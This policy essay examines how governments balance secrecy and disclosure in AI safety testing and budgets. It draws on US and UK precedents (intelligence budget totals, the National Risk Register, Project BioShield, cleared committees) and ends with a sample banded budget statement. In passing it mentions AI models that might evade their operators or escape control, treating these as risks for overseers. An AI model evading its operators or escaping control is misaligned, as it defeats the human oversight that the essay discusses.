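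Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, and the senators had given the administration 30 days. No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public.

The two July reports show that the Associated Press exaggerated when it wrote in November that publication had stopped, but there is little sign that regular publication has resumed. In late November, the news section of the centre's page on the NIST website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment. According to the same page, the centre is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", which ought to be the easiest kind to publish.

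The administration has also kept the rules for its voluntary testing scheme secret. Only companies in the scheme would see them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents in September. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials were choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products.

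On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Hostile states might learn something from the framework. But the secrecy can't be meant to stop developers from preparing for the tests, because the developers in the scheme are the people who have read the rules.

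### What outsiders lost

The halt did not hide any budget figures. What outsiders lost was evidence for judging how CAISI ought to divide its money among risks.

Suppose a member of Congress wants to know whether CAISI should move $2 million from cyber testing to biological testing. Knowing how fast the best models' abilities are improving in each area would help. For cyber, the member can use AISI's published measurements and the July reports, which compare Chinese models with American ones. For biology, the summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment has one finding, that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive questions than those of American models. The member could make a detailed case for more cyber testing but only a general one for biology.

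Selective secrecy can therefore push money towards risks that have public data, even if those with secret data are worse. Defenders of secrecy could fairly answer that the officials who divide CAISI's budget can see all the results and so don't need the public's help. But the legislators who decide whether CAISI gets $10 million or $100 million can't see the results unless somebody shows them.

### Too much secrecy

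Governments tend to keep secrets they don't need. In 1997 a US commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported that about three million people in government and industry could mark information as classified. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public can't see. It wanted to reduce secrecy rather than abolish it, and argued that officials would protect the most important secrets better if there were fewer of them.

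Later reviews and officials reached similar conclusions. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that security rules encouraged agencies to classify too much and share too little. Officials risk punishment if they release harmful information, but almost never for keeping harmless information secret. That year Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be classified. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, recommended protecting officials who decide in good faith not to classify something. In 2022 Avril Haines, then the head of US intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by slowing the sharing of information.

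Some evidence supports the defenders of secrecy. Haave's figure was a guess made at a hearing, not a count. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general found some overclassification but did not believe that this had concealed wrongdoing or saved anyone from embarrassment. A department that classifies too many routine memos may still be right to classify an assessment of biological weapons.

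But secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. Published priorities would not add to that risk, because they are already public.

### Errors and political control

Outsiders can't correct an assessment they haven't seen. In the late 1950s, American politicians argued for more spending on missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1960 the CIA still expected the Soviet Union to have more than a hundred long-range missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

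This example also supports the defenders of secrecy, though it is often used against them. The correction came largely from photographs taken by secret satellites, not from outside critics. Openness would have helped only if somebody outside government had better evidence. Outsiders are more likely to have better evidence about AI than they were about Soviet missiles, since universities and companies can test many of the same models as the government, but they are less likely to have it about a hostile state's plans.

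Secrecy also lets politicians choose which findings the public hears. In October 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrote a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons and published a shorter version. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had left out caveats and some of the disagreement among agencies, which made the conclusions look more certain. Publishing the full assessment would have shown readers where the agencies disagreed, though it wouldn't have guaranteed the right answer, because the secret version was badly wrong too.

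Some critics of the White House's new arrangement with CAISI have a similar fear, and told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Others see an advantage, because being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

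Defenders of secrecy could add that experts are more candid in private. Prat's model gives them some support, since officials whose choices are public may follow prevailing opinion instead of their evidence. But even if the public couldn't see the findings of CAISI's staff, the White House could, and it has already removed one of the centre's directors within days of his appointment. Staff who worry about their jobs have more reason to please the White House than the public, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice if they do.

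## Arrangements between full publication and full secrecy

A government that keeps an assessment secret can still publish a total, a summary or a list. It can also let a few outsiders read the rest, or release it later. The United States and Britain have long used these arrangements for intelligence, disasters and biological weapons, and their experience shows how each one fails.

### A public total: the US intelligence budget

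The US Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money, but Congress hid the CIA's budget inside the Defense Department's for decades. A 1949 law let other agencies transfer money to the CIA, and Representative Carl Vinson said openly that this was the only way to conceal the amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*.

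In 1967 William Richardson, a taxpayer, asked the government for the CIA's accounts. The Treasury sent him its general statement of federal spending, which left them out. Richardson sued, arguing that he couldn't vote intelligently without knowing how the CIA spent its money. In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that he had no right to bring the case because every citizen shared any harm he had suffered. It didn't decide whether secret accounts were constitutional. In practice, the duty to publish therefore depends on Congress, and a citizen who sued for a breakdown of AI safety spending would probably lose for the same reason.

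Opponents of disclosure predicted that a large change in the total intelligence budget would alert adversaries to a new programme, and that officials who published the total would then have to explain what it included. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, released totals for 1997 and 1998 and then stopped. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended publishing both the total and the amount for each agency, as FAS's *9-11 Commission Repudiates Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (2004) reported. Congress adopted only the recommendation to publish the total. Since 2007 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish it within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, unless the president tells Congress that this would damage national security. Since 2011 the director's office (ODNI) has also published the amount it requests, according to ODNI's *IC Budget*.

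The published total covers national agencies such as the CIA, and the Pentagon releases a separate total for military intelligence. The figures below come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

| Fiscal year | National intelligence | Military intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7bn | $27.9bn |
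| 2024 | $76.5bn | $29.8bn |
| 2025 | $73.3bn | $27.8bn |
| 2026 | $78.1bn | $30.9bn |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9bn | $50bn |

Neither prediction seems to have come true. Officials have kept disclosure to the total, and ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out releasing any other classified figures. The Pentagon said in October 2026 that releasing its total did not jeopardize classified activities, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Damage to a secret operation might itself be secret, but the Pentagon would have strong reason to object to the releases if it had seen any. It has even published a request for 62% more than its 2026 budget, which shows adversaries that it is planning something big without revealing what it is.

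The totals haven't given the public much influence either. Anyone can see that Congress provided $3.8 billion less for national intelligence in 2026 than the agencies requested, but not whether the cut fell on satellites or on spies. Nor could anyone have used the total to debate how money was divided between the CIA and the NSA. In 2013 The Washington Post published parts of a secret budget that Edward Snowden had leaked, which showed that the CIA had requested $14.7 billion, nearly 50% more than the NSA. Many outsiders had assumed the NSA was the larger agency.

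The government publishes the amount Congress provided only after the year is over, so the requested figure is the one voters and legislators can still act on.

A public total would not be new for CAISI, but it could be more useful for the NSA's secret testing of AI models, whose cost is hidden inside the intelligence budget. Congress could require the total cost of all secret AI testing to be published without revealing which models or abilities the NSA tests.

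### A public summary: Britain's National Risk Register

British officials keep a secret National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and has 95 entries, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

For each entry in the UK's National Risk Register, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and place it in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. For attacks, the period is two years, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. Britain already publishes rough odds for some attacks, though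 the guide acknowledges that it leaves out some highly sensitive areas.

The guide classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, rather than giving it its own place on this grid. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method, and AI is one of 26 in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Officials who update the secret assessment must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen sudden emergencies. The guide's example is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

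This treatment suits gradual job losses better than loss of control, which could happen suddenly. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment but said that DSIT's own AI risk register includes them. DSIT does not appear to have published that register, and loss of control isn't among the new or most significant risks in the 2026 guide. Readers can't compare the likelihood of losing control of an AI system with the published likelihoods of floods and pandemics.

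The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) described a "culture of secrecy" around the risk assessment. Some of the scientific agencies that were supposed to check the assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it. David Blagden, a security scholar, told the committee that secrecy made sense for attacks but not for natural hazards, where it mainly kept out useful criticism. The committee read the less secret of the assessment's two versions and concluded that much of it should be public.

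Publishing Britain's estimate of deaths from a coronavirus pandemic did not get it corrected. In a debate on the report, the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled that officials had expected up to 100 deaths and that some 211,000 people had since died, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. The committee took the figure of 100 from the public register of 2017, so anyone could have challenged it for more than two years before the pandemic. But the register gave the conclusion without the reasoning, which made the figure much harder to dispute. For AI, a published band of "1–5%" would have the same weakness unless officials also described the scenario and the evidence they had used.

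The criticism changed the register. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a minister saying that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations at least in part. In the next edition, the Cabinet Office (2023) gave the public register the same structure as the secret assessment for the first time and withheld information in only a few cases, for security or commercial reasons. Outside experts now also review the risks.

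*Are we ready?* (2026), from another House of Lords committee, argues that the public still doesn't have a full picture of hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran, and tells the government to stop being "squeamish". Assessments outside the register can stay hidden too. Adrian Ramsay, a Green MP, complained in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) that the government had released only part of an intelligence assessment of biodiversity loss, and only after a freedom of information request.

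The closest American equivalent is the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, which is written as prose without a scoring grid. The March 2026 edition treats AI largely as a contest with China for national power, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026) reported that the assessment's structure had changed and that it covered less of the world and a shorter period ahead. When a threat disappears from a document like this, readers can't tell whether the danger has fallen or the editors have lost interest. Readers can more easily notice and ask about an entry that disappears from a numbered grid.

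Neither document commits the government to spend anything.

### A public list that unlocks money: Project BioShield

The United States has tied a list of threats to a budget at least once. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials wanted companies to develop vaccines and drugs that nobody would buy unless there was an attack. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 promised them a government customer. *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, an official account of the department's programmes, describes how it works:

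1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the health department and determines that a particular agent, such as anthrax, is a material threat to the US population.
2. The health department judges what an attack would do to public health and which countermeasures the country needs.
3. If no suitable countermeasure exists, the two departments ask the president or the White House budget office to authorize the use of a special reserve fund.
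4. The health department signs a contract and pays from the fund.

Congress put $5.6 billion in the fund for ten years. BARDA manages the contracts, and its *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs* counted 17 products stockpiled against six threats. The names of the agents and much of the spending on each are public, but the detailed estimates of how an attack might happen are not. The list had to be public to work, because a company won't spend years on a smallpox drug without knowing that the government wants one.

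The determinations don't rank the threats, so the health department has to set its own order for buying countermeasures against the listed agents, according to *Project BioShield Act* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The money could also be wasted. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* reported that by 2007 the department had awarded about $2.3 billion in contracts but had cancelled the largest, $878 million for an anthrax vaccine, because the company missed a deadline. One advantage of publishing the sums is that everyone could see this failure.

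The secret part had a problem that readers of the public list couldn't have discovered. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the department's assessment of bioterrorism risks. It found serious faults and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed them. One fault was that the model assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, although terrorists would respond to American defences. If the country stockpiled an anthrax vaccine, for example, they might switch to another agent.

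An AI version might let ministers release money for defences by naming a material threat, such as "AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks". Each sum would then be tied to a published threat. But this would favour dangers that officials can describe as precisely as a pathogen. Loss of control of an AI system could happen in many ways, and there may be no product the government can buy to prevent it.

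### Overseers with security clearance

A legislature can check secret spending by letting some members read what the public can't. Congress does this with a classified annex, a secret part of an otherwise public document. The annual intelligence bill refers to a secret schedule that lists the amount for each programme, and the House and Senate intelligence committees examine it with cleared staff. A similar annex for CAISI could show exactly how much it spends on each kind of biological test.

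Before those committees existed, a handful of senior members oversaw the CIA's budget. For years Richard Russell chaired both the Senate Armed Services Committee and the Senate subcommittee on defence spending. Many historians have called this oversight perfunctory, although the Congressional Research Service notes evidence that Congress looked closely at expensive surveillance systems.

Cleared overseers are the only people outside the executive who can compare an assessment with a budget, but they can't tell voters what they found. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had interpreted a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any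 data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't correct it in public, and voters found out three months later from Snowden's leaks.

Overseers may also fail to understand what they read. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the vice-president that he couldn't evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. A legislator would need expert help even more when reading a secret report on whether an AI model can evade its operators.

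Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament and reads secret material from agencies such as MI5. It publishes reports, but the prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian threats to Britain. He didn't clear it for publication until after the December election, and it came out in July 2020. AISI is not an intelligence agency, so ministers would probably have to extend the committee's remit before it could review AISI's secret work.

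Overseers can partly solve the problem by publishing a verdict without the evidence. In 2021 the Lords committee read the secret risk assessment and, without discussing its contents, reported that much of the secrecy was unwarranted. A security-cleared committee could likewise publish "we have seen the threat assessment and think loss of control gets too little money", along with the number of members who disagreed. That would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. Voters would have to trust the verdict, but they would have some reason to if members of rival parties agreed on it. A human overseer can also question officials and change their mind, which makes this safer than the untested idea of having AI agents read secret assessments for citizens.

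### Delayed release and outside review

Most secrets lose their value eventually. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, and Britain transfers most of its records to the National Archives after 20. Records released that late are useful to historians, but they come far too late to correct a budget. Shorter delays work when officials can predict what will make the information safe to publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline also stops the maker from delaying indefinitely. A deadline wouldn't work for instructions that help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can fix people's biological vulnerabilities the way a company fixes software.

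Publishing records after a delay doesn't remove the pressure on experts to conform. In 1993 the officials who set US interest rates learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and they agreed to publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to disagree with the chairman during discussions. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found signs of conformity, but it found that members prepared better too, and this effect seemed stronger. AISI could reasonably publish the record of a budget decision a year later, as long as it expected somewhat more cautious meetings.

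A government can instead ask an outsider to read the secret material and publish a judgment. In 2016 the British lawyer David Anderson and a small team of security-cleared experts reviewed four surveillance powers, studying about 60 secret cases. He reported publicly that the agencies had proved their need for three of the powers but not yet for the fourth, which let them hack many devices at once. Readers couldn't check the cases, but reviewers are more believable when they reject part of the government's argument.

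None of this helps if the government keeps the review to itself, as DSIT seems to have done with SaferAI's review of AISI.

### A sample budget statement for four AI risks

The table below shows an invented budget statement for an agency with £100 million a year. Ministers and a cleared committee would read the complete version, which is in the middle column.

| Line | Complete version | What the public sees |
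|---|---|---|
| Total | £100m | Public |
| Order of priority | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, fraud | Public |
| Cyberattack | £36m | Banded: £30m–£40m |
| – including repairs to one water company's control systems | £2m | Delayed until the repairs are finished |
| Biological and chemical weapons | £24m, up from £21m | Banded: £20m–£30m |
| – including tests prompted by intelligence about one group | £3m, new this year | Secret |
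| Chance of a severe biological attack within two years | 0.6% | Banded: 0.2–1% |
| Loss of control | £18m | Public |
| – including tests of one company's unreleased model | £1m | Delayed until the model's release |
| Fraud | £10m | Public |
| Software and computing that serve several risks | £12m | Public |
| Reasons for each sum | Test results, public evidence and intelligence | Public, except for intelligence and company secrets |

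An agency could publish its total safety spending and the order in which it prioritizes the four risks. Agencies already publish totals, and the four risks are too broad for their order to help an attacker. The agency should publish the order on the same date each year, so that the timing of a change doesn't reveal when it learned something.

**Cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons.** Publishing an exact figure for a risk this broad would usually be harmless, but the agency has moved £3 million to biological tests because of secret intelligence, and an unexplained rise from £21 million to £24 million might alert the group. Both figures fall in the £20 million to £30 million band, so publishing only the band hides the change.

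The agency has to use the band every year, because introducing it only when there was something to hide would signal that there was. It also has to band a second line. If biological and chemical weapons were the only banded line, anyone could subtract the other lines from the total and get £24 million. If cyberattack is banded too, subtraction shows only that the two add up to £60 million.

Bands can still reveal a change. If the starting figure is equally likely to be anywhere in a £10 million band, a £3 million rise has a 30% chance of moving it into the next one. Wider bands would hide more from both attackers and voters. Even with £10 million bands, biological spending could grow by almost half without the public version showing it, so the cleared committee needs the exact figures.

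Publishing the water company's £2 million figure would point attackers to a weak target, so the agency should withhold the figure until the repairs are finished. It should also set a date for explaining any delay to the committee, because otherwise leaving the repairs unfinished would be the easiest way to avoid embarrassment.

The intelligence-led tests stay secret because revealing even their existence could expose a source. The committee should ask every year whether that is still true.

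The chance of a biological attack is given as a band from the National Risk Register's scale. The top of the band is five times the bottom, which is too wide a range for calculating the best budget but narrow enough to show whether officials consider an attack likely or remote.

The £18 million for loss of control can be public because publishing it wouldn't help an AI system escape or show a criminal where to attack. Publishing the £1 million for one company's model might reveal when the company plans to release it. If the company never releases the model, the agency could publish the sum after a year without naming the company.

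**Fraud and shared costs.** Neither figure contains information about a particular bank's defences or a particular test. The agency lists shared costs on a separate line, as the Commission did in its testing contract.

In the public version of its reasons for the spending, the agency might explain that AI models now give better laboratory advice, a claim that outside scientists could check. It should also state that some reasons are secret. Otherwise readers might think the public evidence was meant to justify the whole sum and wrongly conclude that the agency had made a mistake.

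A member of parliament with only the public version could work out that cyberattack gets between 1.7 and 2.2 times as much as loss of control, and ask the minister to defend that. Knowing the exact ratio, which is 2, would not change the question much.

### Where the precedents fit AI badly

Hiding sums in a total works less well for AI safety spending than for intelligence spending, because the budgets are smaller. A secret $3 million project is about 0.004% of the US national intelligence budget, so nobody could detect it. In a budget of £100 million, a £3 million project is 3%, and a careful reader might notice it. Small agencies therefore need to publish some sums as bands or put them in a secret annex, even where a large agency could hide the same sums in its total.

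AI also changes faster than the dangers these arrangements were designed for. Anthrax is much the same threat as it was in 2004, so a ten-year fund and a fixed list made sense. But if the cyber tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every five months, they will become about 28 times as long over the two-year period for which the National Risk Register estimates the likelihood of an attack. A single estimate would not fit both the start and the end of that period. An AI register would need shorter periods and a rule that certain test results trigger an update before the next edition is due. Spending bands could still be updated annually, because budgets can't change as fast as models do.

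The hardest difference to deal with is who owns the evidence. A government can decide to declassify an intelligence assessment it holds, but it has less freedom to publish evidence from AI models that companies lend voluntarily. The National Risk Register already leaves out a little information for commercial reasons, and in an AI assessment the same exception could cover most of the best evidence. Even legislators with security clearance might not see that evidence if the company had shared it only with the testing agency.

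Governments could deal with part of this before testing starts by agreeing with each developer on what the government may publish, what it may show a committee with security clearance, and when the rest becomes public. A developer that wants a government's approval or advice has some reason to accept. An agency that has no legal right to see the model, and so depends entirely on the developer's goodwill, may have to accept tighter limits on what it can disclose.
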